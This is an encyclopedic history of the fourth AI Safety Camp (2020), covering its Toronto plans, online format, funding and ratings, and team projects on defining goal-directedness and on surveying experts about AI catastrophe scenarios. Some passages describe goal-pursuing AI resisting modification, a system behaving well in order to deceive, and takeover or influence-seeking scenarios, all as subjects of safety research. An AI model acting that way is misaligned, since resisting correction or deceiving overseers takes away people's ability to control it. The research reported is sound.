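# The Fourth AI Safety Camp (May 2020), Planned for Toronto and Held Online

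## What AI Safety Camp was and what was planned for Toronto

The fourth AI Safety Camp (AISC4) was a ten-day research event for newcomers to AI safety, held online from 1 to 10 May 2020. Its organisers had planned to run it in Toronto, as the first camp in the series outside Europe, but cancelled the in-person event because of the COVID-19 pandemic. AI Safety Camp's own statistics list the edition as "Virtual (Toronto pivot)", though some descriptions still wrongly place it in Toronto.

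AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit programme, running since 2018, in which small teams of newcomers try out AI safety research by doing a project together. Its format has changed since the early years. Groundless, a group offering three tracks in the 2026 edition, advertised that edition as a three-month online programme.

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people want and to prevent serious harm when they don't. *AI Safety Camp*, a short entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this field's writing appears, describes the programme's subject as open problems in "reducing AI existential risk". An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who worry about this risk from AI mostly have in mind future systems much more capable than any that existed in 2020, but they often study the problem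 in small systems that already exist.

Several of the AISC4 projects concerned reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that scores the agent's behaviour and so determines what it learns to do. Problems arise when this rule leaves out something its designers care about. If a robot earns points only for crossing a room quickly, for example, it has no incentive to avoid a vase in its path. A team at the first camp worked on such side effects in simple grid-shaped test worlds. The camps also included research on how governments and companies should handle AI, usually under the name of policy or strategy.

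### How the early camps worked

The idea came from Linda Linsefors, who in late 2017 was looking for other AI safety researchers to work with. According to AI Safety Camp's account of the first camp, she went to a London conference of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers) hoping to find a solution that would also help others in her position. She left with a vague plan for a research retreat. Remmelt Ellen, whom she met around that time, helped her draw up a form for interested people, and a team of volunteer organisers formed within a week.

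In their 2018 proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, AI Safety Camp's organisers described a bottleneck in the shortage of experts with time to train or organise aspiring researchers. They planned to have newcomers mostly teach each other and to ask experts only for occasional advice. Because the camp had no teachers and the organisers did not want to spend it persuading sceptics, they looked for applicants who already took the problem seriously and knew enough, as a group, to attempt some research.

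For the first camp, the organisers invited every applicant to an interview call. Accepted applicants listed the topics they wanted to work on, then formed teams around the most popular ideas over a series of calls. They could attend the camp only if they found a team. The organisers later regretted the uncertainty this caused, and admitted that they had tried to settle people, topics and teams at once. They also concluded that teams should have at most four people, after a group of five found its topic too small and split in two.

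The teams then prepared from home for about six weeks, meeting by call and chat. Each team decided how to use the time. Some divided up the reading, and others wrote a research proposal and sent it to senior researchers for comment. The aim was to finish studying beforehand so that nobody would spend the camp reading papers.

The research sprint followed, with teams working together full-time in one place for ten days. On Gran Canaria, the teams presented their research ideas on the fourth day, took the seventh day off and presented their results on the tenth. The fifth and sixth days included sessions to identify what was holding a team back. A few participants found the sessions surprisingly useful, but they took up daylight hours that teams wanted for research, and the organisers advised later camps to make them optional and move them to the evening. In AI Safety Camp's feedback from the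 second camp, one participant compared the event to "a hackathon for research projects".

The first camp took place in Las Palmas, Gran Canaria, from 12 to 22 April 2018, with 20 participants in five teams. The second ran from 4 to 14 October 2018 at Louti, near Prague, with 27 people in ten teams. The third was in Madrid from 26 April to 5 May 2019, with 28 people in nine teams. The format stayed much the same. For the second camp, AI Safety Camp advertised seven weeks of preparation instead of six, and told applicants that the aim was to publish a research paper, an extensive blog post or a code repository.

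Papers were the rarest of the three. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs, which is open to additions, has sixteen entries for the first three camps, four of them papers. The most successful began on Gran Canaria, where James Bell, Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse started a project on reinforcement learning in situations where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for a spotlight presentation in 2021, more than three years after the camp. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, from the second camp, published a paper on AI governance and the policymaking process. A ten-day sprint is very short for research, so a good project probably needed its team to keep working after the camp, as happened with the NeurIPS paper.

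Expert advice was harder to arrange than the proposal had assumed. Many senior researchers were slow to answer the first organisers' emails. The organisers risked approaching people with the wrong specialism if they wrote before the teams had chosen their topics, but waiting might leave too little time for a reply. The first teams had to look for advisers themselves. The organisers hoped that starting earlier would fix this at later camps, but the worry came up again when a funder looked at the programme in 2019.

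### The plan for Toronto

In January 2020, after three camps in Europe, AI Safety Camp announced that it was "coming to North America", with the next camp planned for Toronto in early May. The organisers offered early-career AI researchers, and people in other fields who hoped to switch into AI safety, the chance to do "real, publishable research" on technical or policy questions. Attendance was free, and a grant would cover room and board, but the organisers did not mention travel. They had limited places, would choose participants based on their applications, and had extended the deadline to 19 January.

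The announcement does not name a venue, host institution or organisers. It referred readers to a Toronto page on the camp's website for details, but that page is no longer available. The funder's report and AISC's statistics do not name a venue or host either, so it is unclear where in the city the teams would have lived and worked, or why the organisers chose Toronto.

The format is better documented. Participants were asked on the AISC4 feedback form to rate the application process, the preparation phase, topic generation and team formation, much as on the forms for the earlier camps. The organisers had evidently kept the established sequence, whatever else changed when the sprint moved online.

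AISC's record lists seven organisers: Cynthia Yoon, Nix Goldowsky-Dill, Sebastian Kosch, JJ Hepburn, Andrew Player, Remmelt Ellen and Colin Bested. Ellen had the longest history with the programme. He handled meetings and logistics for the first camp, advised the organisers of the second and helped to organise the third. Kosch had taken part in the Madrid camp, in a team that studied attention in reinforcement-learning agents, meaning which parts of its input an agent relies on when it acts. The other five do not appear among the organisers of the earlier camps or in the list of those camps' outputs. Some of them may still have attended, because the list covers only teams that produced something.

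It was not unusual for nearly all of AISC's organisers to change between camps. Most of the first camp's organisers were exhausted by the end of it, and several of its participants took over the second. Five of the eight Madrid organisers had been participants before. Even so, Ellen was the only Madrid organiser who went on to AISC4, and the new group was taking the camp to a new continent.

### The grant and the reasons for it

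The grant in the announcement came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism fund. The fund paid out $29,000 in November 2019, most of the roughly $40,000 that AISC4 raised. Habryka (2019), one of the fund's managers, explained the grant publicly in three sentences, as the fund had been too busy that autumn for the long write-ups of earlier rounds. He wrote that this was the LTFF's third grant to AISC, so the basic reasoning was mostly the same as before. He had contacted more past participants, and their responses were "overall, quite positive". He had also come to believe that programmes of this type mattered more than he had first thought.

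The "basic reasoning" comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, in which Habryka recommended $25,000 for the Madrid camp. He had heard mostly good things from people who had attended, and the material he had seen suggested that the camp steered newcomers towards rigorous, technical work. He also thought that Europe offered few similar opportunities and that the cost was small relative to the likely benefit. But he was not sure that he had seen significant results from the earlier camps, and he worried about conflict at long residential events. Past reviews suggested that such conflict had already affected many participants.

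He was more doubtful in the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, where he recommended a further $41,000 but called it the grant he was most uncertain about in that round. He had little evidence about how the last two camps had gone, and his biggest concern was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship. Every team at the second camp had produced a write-up or some code, which he took as a very good sign. But he saw no sign that any established researcher had commented on the work, and he considered such comments among the most important things a newcomer can get. He said he would not fund another camp "without spending significantly more time investigating the program". After approving the grant, he learned that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, a summer school with some of the same organisers.

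The Toronto grant followed less than three months later. Habryka had spoken to more past participants, which went some way towards the investigation he had promised and replaced feedback that had turned out to be about the wrong event. But he did not say how many people he had asked, and he did not return to the question of mentorship. His earlier argument that Europe had too few opportunities supported a camp near Madrid or Prague, but hardly one in Canada. The remaining reasons were favourable testimony from participants, a low price and a growing belief in this type of programme. These may well be enough for a $29,000 grant to a programme that had already run three times, but they are not an independent finding that the camps produced good research.

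Habryka used two names for the grant. He listed it among the recipients as "AI Safety Camp Toronto" but headed his explanation "AI Safety Camp #5". Both names also appear in *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, 2020), a copy of the report that he posted on a forum on 5 January. He did not explain the number, but it very probably comes from the August grant. The applicants for that grant had asked for help with "the 4th AI Safety Camp", which Habryka noted they were renaming the AI Safety Research Program. It ran under the new name from October 2019 to March 2020 and, according to the AI Safety Research Program's *AISRP 2019* page, consisted of a workshop near Oxford, ten weeks of remote work and a retreat near Prague. If Habryka counted it as the fourth camp, Toronto would be the fifth, and he did count the August grant among the fund's three grants to AISC.

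AISC does not count the renamed programme in its numbering. Its statistics list the edition planned for Toronto as the fourth camp and the online edition that ran from January to May 2021 as AISC5. AISC5 was funded with money left over from AISC4.

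## How the camp ran online, what it cost and how participants rated it

Applications for Toronto closed on 19 January 2020, and by 18 April the organisers had given up on meeting in person. The *Predicted AI alignment event/meeting calendar* (2019), a monthly list of events in the field, was last updated that day. Its entry for AISC4 placed the camp in "cyberspace" and described the organisers as "doing their best putting together a virtual camp".

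The decision may have been made several weeks earlier. The calendar's maintainer flagged entries that had changed since the previous update, which was probably in mid-March, and this entry has no flag. But two other events that had moved online are not flagged either, so the maintainer may not have flagged every change. Other Canadian events planned for May were cancelled that spring. CASCA's *Canadian Astroparticle Physics Summer School 2020 Cancelled* (2020), a notice on the Canadian Astronomical Society's website, cites the government's closure of international travel, provincial states of emergency and travel bans at research institutes. The same border restrictions would have affected anyone coming to AISC4 from abroad. If the organisers allowed the six or seven weeks of preparation usual at earlier camps, the teams started work around mid-March and may well have learned of the change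 after they had begun.

### Ten days in video rooms

The organisers kept the early-May slot and the ten-day length, and replaced the shared house or hostel with video rooms on Lifesize, a conferencing service. Little else about those ten days is on record, and no organiser or participant seems to have published the daily timetable or described how the teams handled any time differences.

The feedback questions in AI Safety Camp's statistics give some idea of what the organisers thought mattered. The organisers stopped asking about the location, the beds and the food, and asked instead about the technology, the mentors and how easy it was to get feedback. So the teams had mentors of some kind, though the statistics do not include their names. The organisers also stopped asking for a rating of the research sprint, which is a pity, because the move online changed that part of the camp most.

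In May 2020 the teams had to do both the preparation and the sprint remotely. Participants in earlier camps had already found remote work difficult. Preparation had always happened over calls and chat, and participants at all three in-person camps rated it lower than the sprint. The gap was widest near Prague in 2018, at 3.33 out of 5 against 4.48. In feedback from that camp, one participant complained that it was hard to do maths over the internet, and another that it was hard to work over Skype. A third thought that being in one place was "vital for getting on the same page" but not for the work itself, and suspected that programming projects were different.

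### Who took part

AISC4 had 36 applicants, compared with 69 for the Madrid camp. The organisers interviewed 31 and accepted 32, so at least one person got in without an interview. Of those accepted, 24 joined the camp and worked in six teams. AI Safety Camp's list of outputs includes four of these teams.

The pandemic can't explain the fall in applications, since the deadline passed in January. Having fewer applicants made the camp much less selective. Although the organisers had advertised limited places, they accepted 89% of applicants, compared with 58% for Madrid and 65% for the camp near Prague. Only the first camp had a similar rate, accepting 27 of 31 applicants (87%).

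The change from ten days in Toronto to ten days of video calls does not seem to have driven many people away before the camp began. A quarter of those accepted did not take part, compared with between 26% and 30% at the three in-person camps.

### The money

The organisers budgeted $40,253 and raised $40,014. They spent $11,162, or $465 per participant, and had $28,852 left. If the same 24 people had met in Toronto and used the whole budget, the camp would have cost nearly $1,700 per participant.

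The cost of $465 per participant was quite high for a camp without rooms or meals. The first two in-person camps cost €579 and €547 per participant, and AISC6, another online edition, cost only $67 to run. AISC did not itemise the spending. Some of the money may have gone on organisers' pay or venue deposits, but this is a guess.

The source of some of the income is also unclear. The LTFF grant that Habryka announced was $29,000, which leaves about $11,000 unexplained, and AISC4 carried over no money from the Madrid camp. The programme's entry on the Effective Altruism Forum lists totals up to July 2022 of $290,000 from the Future Fund, $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (the LTFF's parent organisation) and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but doesn't break them down by edition.

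The surplus was within $150 of the full LTFF grant and went to AISC5, which received no new funding, spent $10,191 and had $18,660 left at the end. The money raised for one camp in Toronto therefore paid for two online camps, with nearly half left over.

### What participants thought

AISC received 19 feedback forms, one of them apparently from a participant who dropped out early. Every AISC4 average is possible with 18 answers but not with 19, so the organisers seem to have left out that person's answers. The table compares the results with those for the Madrid camp and for AISC5, which was also online but lasted four months. Scores are out of 5 unless marked otherwise.

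| Question | AISC3 (in person) | AISC4 (online, ten days) | AISC5 (online, four months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp as a whole | 4.46 (older wording) | 3.83 | 4.16 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.58 | 8.44 of 10 | 8.21 of 10 |
| Own productivity | not asked | 3.33 | 3.32 |
| Application process | 4.35 | 4.22 | 4.74 |
| Preparation phase | 3.85 | 3.83 | not listed |
| Topic generation | 3.92 | 4.11 | 4.06 |
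| Team formation | 4.27 | 3.83 | 4.22 |
| Mentors and feedback | not asked | 3.72 | 3.58 |
| Technology | not asked | 4.17 | 4.29 |
| Socialising | 3.31 | 3.39 | not asked |
| Would ask a teammate for help | not asked | 4.33 | 4.00 |
| Would ask someone on another team | not asked | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The technology worked well enough, and participants were at least as happy with the socialising as people had been in Madrid, which is surprising for a camp held on video calls. They were also more willing to ask each other for help than participants in any later edition for which AISC has published ratings. Ten days together, even online, may have created closer ties than months of part-time work did.

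Participants were less happy with how much they got done. They also gave a fairly low score to mentors and feedback, which Habryka had worried about in 2019. That score rose to 4.11 at AISC6, where mentors chose the topics.

AISC separately recorded the views of four more advanced participants, such as people who had already published with a researcher at an AI safety organisation. Two were really happy working with their teams, and two guessed that the camp was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done. On each question, the other two participants' views were unclear. On average, the four rated the camp 8 out of 10 as something to recommend and their own productivity 3 out of 5, slightly below the group as a whole. Four people are too few to show that the camp suited beginners better, but their answers are little evidence that it suited experienced researchers especially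 well.

### Did going online make the camp worse?

Satisfaction with the camp as a whole fell by 0.63 between Madrid and AISC4. AISC describes the Madrid camp as "probably our least well-organised edition", and its score was already below the 4.75 and 4.76 of the two camps before it.

The organisers reworded the rating question when the camp moved online. Participants in the three in-person camps said how they felt about the camp, while those at AISC4 and later said how satisfied they were with it. People can feel warmly about ten days with new friends and still be only fairly satisfied with the camp. No in-person camp used the newer wording, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the question using these ratings.

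The recommendation score is a partial check, because the organisers changed its scale but not the question. AISC doubled Madrid's 4.58 to get 9.16, so AISC4's 8.44 was a fall of 0.72. Doubling is crude because the old scale started at 1. Stretching that scale to run from 0 to 10 gives Madrid 8.95 and a fall of about half a point. Either way, participants were less keen to recommend the online camp than the Madrid one, and every later online edition with published ratings also scored below Madrid on this question.

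The sample is small, but one or two unhappy people could not have caused the drop in satisfaction. It is equivalent to 11 of the 18 respondents each rating the camp one point lower. Preparation, topic generation and the application process had always been remote, and their scores stayed close to Madrid's. Team formation scored lower, but the move online does not easily explain that, since earlier teams had also formed over calls before anyone met. The smaller pool of people and topics may have had more to do with it.

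AISC5 is the best evidence that being online was not the whole problem. It also took place during the pandemic, but scored 4.16 on the same satisfaction question. AI Safety Camp described it as a four-month virtual camp with intensive coworking sprints and a final weekend of presentations. Its participants had applied for an online programme and its organisers had months to design one, whereas AISC4's participants had applied for a trip to Toronto and its organisers had only weeks to plan an online camp. Still, AISC5 scored slightly lower than AISC4 on recommendations and no higher on productivity, so spreading the work over four months did not fix everything. Productivity scores stayed between 3.3 and 3.6 at every online camp up to 2024, and nobody asked an in-person group the same question.

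Going online probably lowered satisfaction somewhat, but part of AISC4's low score very likely came from changing plans in a hurry and holding the camp in the first months of the pandemic.

### The format after 2020

The programme never returned to the old format for its main event. AISC6, in 2022, was online again and lasted nearly five months. It drew 229 applicants, about six times as many as AISC4, and 45 of them took part.

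The exception was AISC7, an invitation-only retreat held from 9 to 18 October 2022 at Louti, the site near Prague that the second camp had used. Eleven people attended and a twelfth worked remotely. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had funded some of AISC's grants, AISC did not pay the stipends it had promised. Even without them, the camp cost about $2,000 per participant, more than four times as much as AISC4. The organisers gathered feedback in person and sent out no form, so the newer questions were never put to people who had met face to face.

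From 2023 the organisers recruited research leads, who each proposed a project and then ran a team. This format could grow without many staff. In 2024 two organisers ran an edition with 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. In a funding appeal for the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp said it might restart the in-person version if it raised enough money, depending partly on an outside evaluation that would compare the two formats.

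AI Safety Camp was still online in 2026, with weekly team meetings. It required at least ten hours a week from each project lead and had no money for stipends when it invited applications. The online format began as an emergency measure but became the normal way to run the programme, probably more because it was cheap and easy to expand than because participants preferred it.

### An outside assessment

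The evaluation appeared in January 2024. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, wanted to know how many people had become AI safety researchers who would not have done so without the camp. They surveyed participants from all editions, but only 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer surveys, Holton and Yagudin relied mainly on a second method.

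The assessors looked up the publications of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project and any follow-up to it. They then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course after attending. From this they estimated that 5 to 10% of participants become researchers because of the camp.

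At that rate, AISC4 would have produced one or two new researchers from its 24 participants, at roughly $4,700 to $9,300 each. The assessment does not confirm this, because it has no results for individual camps and does not identify which camp the people in most of its success stories attended. Its own cost estimate, mainly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher, is based on the budgets the organisers were proposing for future camps of about 100 people. AI Safety Camp soon quoted that range in an appeal for donations.

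The count of 101 participants is also slightly off. According to AISC's statistics, 91 people joined the three camps, so the 101 must include some outside collaborators or people who were accepted but never came. The assessors give AISC4's size as 32, which is the number accepted. This changes the percentage only slightly.

The assessors disclosed a conflict of interest. AISC's organisers commissioned the work, paid $10,000 for it and commented on a draft, and Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both been participants. Sam Holton, who led the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, and was surprised to find several. But publication records can show only that people started publishing after a camp. Most applicants are already interested in the subject, so some of the eight would surely have started publishing anyway. The assessors admitted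 this, and did not try to judge the quality of the research.

The sharpest criticism came from Jan Kulveit, an organiser of the second camp, who objected in the comments on Arb Research's post that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the figures for AISC4 to AISC6, which had been virtual and more consistent. That answer is not very convincing for AISC4, a ten-day sprint that the organisers had designed to hold in Toronto. The other two camps ran part-time for months, and AISC6 chose from a far larger pool of applicants. AISC6 also supplied half the participants across the three camps, so it counts most in an average over them.

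Ryan Kidd of MATS, a more selective training programme with established mentors, thought the assessment undervalued the camps by counting only new recruits. He argued that a programme can also help people who would have entered the field anyway become useful sooner, and can train people to lead research.

The assessors tracked only virtual editions, so they also did not provide the comparison with in-person camps that AISC had hoped for. Leech, who had attended the 2018 camp on Gran Canaria, commented that it mainly encouraged him to think of himself as someone who could do this work. He imagined that this effect was 20 times stronger in person, and doubted that the estimates from the online camps would apply to the earlier ones.

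## The teams that studied goal-directedness and expert views of AI risk

Two of AISC4's six teams studied the arguments for worrying about AI. Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang tried to work out what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they considered most likely. Both teams published most of their work weeks or months after the camp.

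### Why it matters whether AI pursues goals

Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe assume that the system has a goal. Whatever the goal is, a system trying to achieve it usually has reason to keep itself running, gather resources and resist attempts to change it. If powerful AI could do useful work without pursuing goals, building it that way might remove much of the danger.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had explored this idea in a series of essays before the camp. He asked whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed and whether making it less so would make it safer, but he relied on intuition for what "goal-directed" meant. One obvious definition is that a goal-directed system maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Shah pointed out that every system fits this definition, because for any behaviour there is a function that gives 1 to exactly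 the history that the behaviour produces and 0 to every other history.

The team wanted a definition of goal-directedness that would not apply to a stone. *Toying With Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2020) collects six short posts, five by Shimi and one by Campolo. Shimi warned that the posts were not fully polished and reflected each author's ideas more than a group consensus.

In one post, Shimi argued that goal-directedness depends only on what a system does, not on its internal workings. Shah's questions were about how safe and useful a system would be, and Shimi thought both depended only on behaviour. If two systems behaved identically but one counted as more goal-directed, the label would not help predict safety or usefulness. One commenter objected that goals might be a cause of behaviour, in which case a definition could well have to refer to that cause. Shimi accepted most of the criticism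 and admitted he had no conclusive argument, but kept his view. He returned to the point in 2021 in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he described the real concern as a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous.

In *Locality of goals*, he also distinguished goals by whether they concern the agent's own inputs or the world outside. His example is a thermostat, whose goal concerns only its sensor reading. A candle under the sensor would satisfy that goal even if the room stayed cold. Most human goals are about the world outside, which is why people tend to refuse a machine that would merely make them feel successful.

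### Trying hard and doing badly

The team's best-known idea appeared in *Focus* (Shimi, 2020), a post published about three weeks after the camp. The post starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behaviour. Shimi agreed with this, but disagreed with people who also predicted that the system would achieve its goal. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it would be odd to conclude that AlphaGo is no longer trying to win.

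Shimi therefore proposed measuring how much a system is trying, which he called its focus. The calculation needs a policy, meaning a rule for what the system does in each state, and a goal, which is a set of states:

1. Define a reward function that gives 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from that reward, including those from the middle of training.
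3. Measure the distance between the system's policy and this collection, for example by counting the states in which they choose different actions. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

In a simple example, an agent on a track of ten squares can either step forward or return to square one, and its goal is square five. A fully trained agent steps forward from squares one to four and returns from all the others, so that it can reach square five again. Simple learning methods work backwards from the reward, so an agent whose training stops early may step forward from squares three and four but still return from one and two. That agent never reaches the goal if it starts at square one.

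Suppose the collection contains just these two policies. The half-trained agent is in the collection, so its distance is zero and it is fully focused on square five, even though it never gets there. An agent that steps forward from every square and stops at the end of the track does pass through square five, but it differs from the fully trained agent in six squares out of ten and from the half-trained one in eight. Its distance is the smaller difference, six-tenths, so it is less focused on square five than the half-trained agent.

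### Problems with the measure

The real collection would be far larger, and Shimi could not say exactly what belonged in it. Training can begin from any policy, so if no minimum amount of training is required, every policy counts as a product of reinforcement learning and every system is fully focused on every goal. He suggested including a policy only after training had updated the value of each state at least once. Collman objected that in Go, an agent that had visited every state would be extremely capable, so the condition brought back the competence the measure was meant to leave out. Shimi dropped the condition and admitted he had no good replacement.

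Campolo found another difficulty, using a chain of states much like the track above. If the goal moves from square five to square six, the fully trained agent changes its behaviour only at square five. On a track of a thousand squares, the agents trained for the two goals would agree on 999 of them, so each would be almost fully focused on the other's goal. Shimi replied that it might be impossible to distinguish the two goals by behaviour alone.

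Very broad goals also score too well. Every system is fully focused on the goal of being in any state at all. In Collman's example, a system whose only goal is to fetch him bananas is fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He suggested testing a system in many environments, including one with no bananas and an easy checkmate on the board, and using its worst result. Shimi liked the idea but noted that widening a goal could still never lower the score. He preferred weighting each goal in inverse proportion to its size, so that trivial goals would count for less.

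Shah agreed that a system could be goal-directed without being fully competent, but he doubted that reinforcement learning was the right standard of comparison. He considered the ability to cope with new situations a key part of goal-directedness, and the policies that reinforcement learning produced at the time were usually terrible at it. SARSA, the algorithm Shimi had suggested as a simple case, learns about each state separately in its basic form, so it can't apply what it learns in one state to the others. Training on every state would avoid this problem, but it would also penalize sensible mistakes. Shah imagined someone who likes sweet things, tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A policy trained on every state would avoid the fruit, so the person would score lower on focus for having tried it.

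Shimi called the fruit example "spot on", though he thought the person could still score well if such mistakes were rare. He added that focus was meant to capture only one aspect of goal-directedness, and that including all possible learning methods would bring in some that generalise better. Shah answered that "all possible" methods would include absurd ones, such as an algorithm that outputs a fixed policy when given a certain goal, so any policy could count as goal-directed. Shimi conceded that reinforcement learning might be the wrong tool. He still believed there was a way to measure focus instead of competence, but said he did not know it yet.

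These objections ruled out the formula but not the distinction behind it. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who commented on *Focus*, had worked with colleagues on software that infers a planner's goal from its actions, including failed attempts, and it outperformed a standard alternative in experiments. This is fairly good evidence that a system's behaviour can reveal its goal even when the system fails to reach it, at least when the possible goals are few and known in advance. Shimi kept the term "focus" but redefined it in a later post, *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, as a set of several numbers for each possible goal.

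### The literature review

Shimi, Campolo and Collman kept working together after the camp. They began a second sequence in November 2020 with Shimi's *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* and followed it in January 2021 with a literature review, the most thorough thing the group wrote. They looked for intuitions that came up repeatedly in AI safety, philosophy and neuroscience, and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition:

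- Goals cannot include every possible utility function, or everything will have a goal.
- The more goal-directed a system is, the better an explanation in terms of goals should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical explanation.
- More goal-directed systems should adapt better when their environment changes.
- They should also take account of consequences further in the future.
- They should pursue their goals more efficiently, but they need only a minimal ability to achieve them.

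The last test keeps the main point of the earlier post. A weak chess player and a strong one both want to win, but they differ in what they know about chess. The test about the future has the narrowest support, since the reviewers found it almost only in writing on AI safety. Neuroscientists and Dennett are willing to call a system goal-directed even if it looks just one step ahead.

The reviewers applied the tests to four existing proposals, not including focus. Dennett's intentional stance did well but was too vague, because he never specified how much better an explanation has to be. The reviewers thought two proposals especially promising. One makes Dennett's idea more precise by treating a system as goal-directed if the most efficient description of what it does is that it maximises a utility function. The other, a formal definition by Vanessa Kosoy, gives a policy a high score if, for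 some goal, every policy that does at least as well takes much longer to describe than the goal. The reviewers admitted that they did not yet fully understand how her definition behaves.

Some readers questioned the method because a definition built from common intuitions might describe how people use the word without clarifying the arguments about AI. Shah wanted a definition that would help explain AI risk and, commenting on a draft, doubted that one based on explainability would reveal much. Richard Ngo, whose own list of criteria was among the four proposals, warned that a system might behave well in order to deceive people, so observing its behaviour would not be enough. The reviewers answered that a good definition should eventually let researchers check a system's internals as well, though they had no method for doing so.

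Goal-directedness remained difficult to measure. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) found the most rigorous definitions hard to compute in realistic settings. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behavioural tests nor probes of a system's internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervening on systems, including language models, to find out whether they store a goal or only appear to.

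### What the camp added

AISC4 deserves little credit for how much Shimi wrote. Remmelt Ellen wrote in AISC's list of outputs that Shimi was working on goal-directedness before he applied and would probably have written about as much without the camp. Ellen was an organiser and had good reason to claim the work as a success, which makes the remark more believable.

The camp may have mattered more for the others. Campolo and Collman commented on Shimi's posts for ten days and were still writing with him eight months later. But Collman was already entering the field by another route, with a $10,000 grant to study AI safety via debate that Habryka had announced alongside the camp's own grant. It is unclear whether the three would have worked together without AISC4.

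### Which catastrophes did researchers expect?

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people who worked on AI risk which scenarios they found most plausible, partly to help researchers decide which ones to examine more closely. The best-known scenario, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world, came from the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2020, critics had challenged it and other researchers had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts.

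In August 2020, the team studying expert views of AI risk sent an online survey to 135 researchers. Most worked at AI safety or governance organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and some were independent. The team received 75 replies (56%) and published a summary in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They said the project originated in both AISC and a summer research fellowship at FHI.

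Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, then estimate how likely it was to have happened in each of five ways. The survey also had an option for other scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little of what people value. |
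| "What failure looks like", part 2, after an essay by Paul Christiano | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. |
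| War | People cause the catastrophe deliberately in a war, for example with nuclear weapons, but it would not have happened without developments in AI. |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups intentionally misuse AI, outside a war of that kind. |

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for other scenarios it was 20%. The question assumed that an AI catastrophe had happened, so these figures do not show how likely the researchers thought one was.

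Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Few thought the scenarios equally likely. 64% gave at least three of the options a probability of 10% or less, while every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. On average, answers were between 9 and 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different answer, that distance would have been about 28 points. Respondents were also unsure of their estimates, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

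The first three scenarios in the table all involve AI systems that escape human control or pursue the wrong goals. The median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%, so such failures remained a central worry but far from the only one. Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario. The team pointed out that these respondents may have come to expect something else to go wrong first, rather than finding the scenario itself less plausible.

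### The survey's limits

The team advised readers to treat the results cautiously and said they would do many things differently in another survey. Several respondents noticed that the scenarios overlapped, which meant that two people with the same view could divide their probabilities differently. Calling one scenario "Superintelligence" was probably a mistake, because Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios.

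*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this could include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, advanced AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The team had intended to include such cases but admitted that they should have told respondents. This is a serious problem for the exact percentages, since some respondents may have had a much wider range of disasters in mind than others. It matters less for the main finding, although some of the apparent disagreement may have come from different readings of the question.

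Clarke later published his lessons from the work. None of the three had experience with surveys, and they had not registered their hypotheses or methods in advance. He wished they had asked more open questions or considered interviews, because the ideas were too vague for precise probabilities. They had tested the questions on about ten people, but sometimes one tester asked for a change and the next wanted it reversed.

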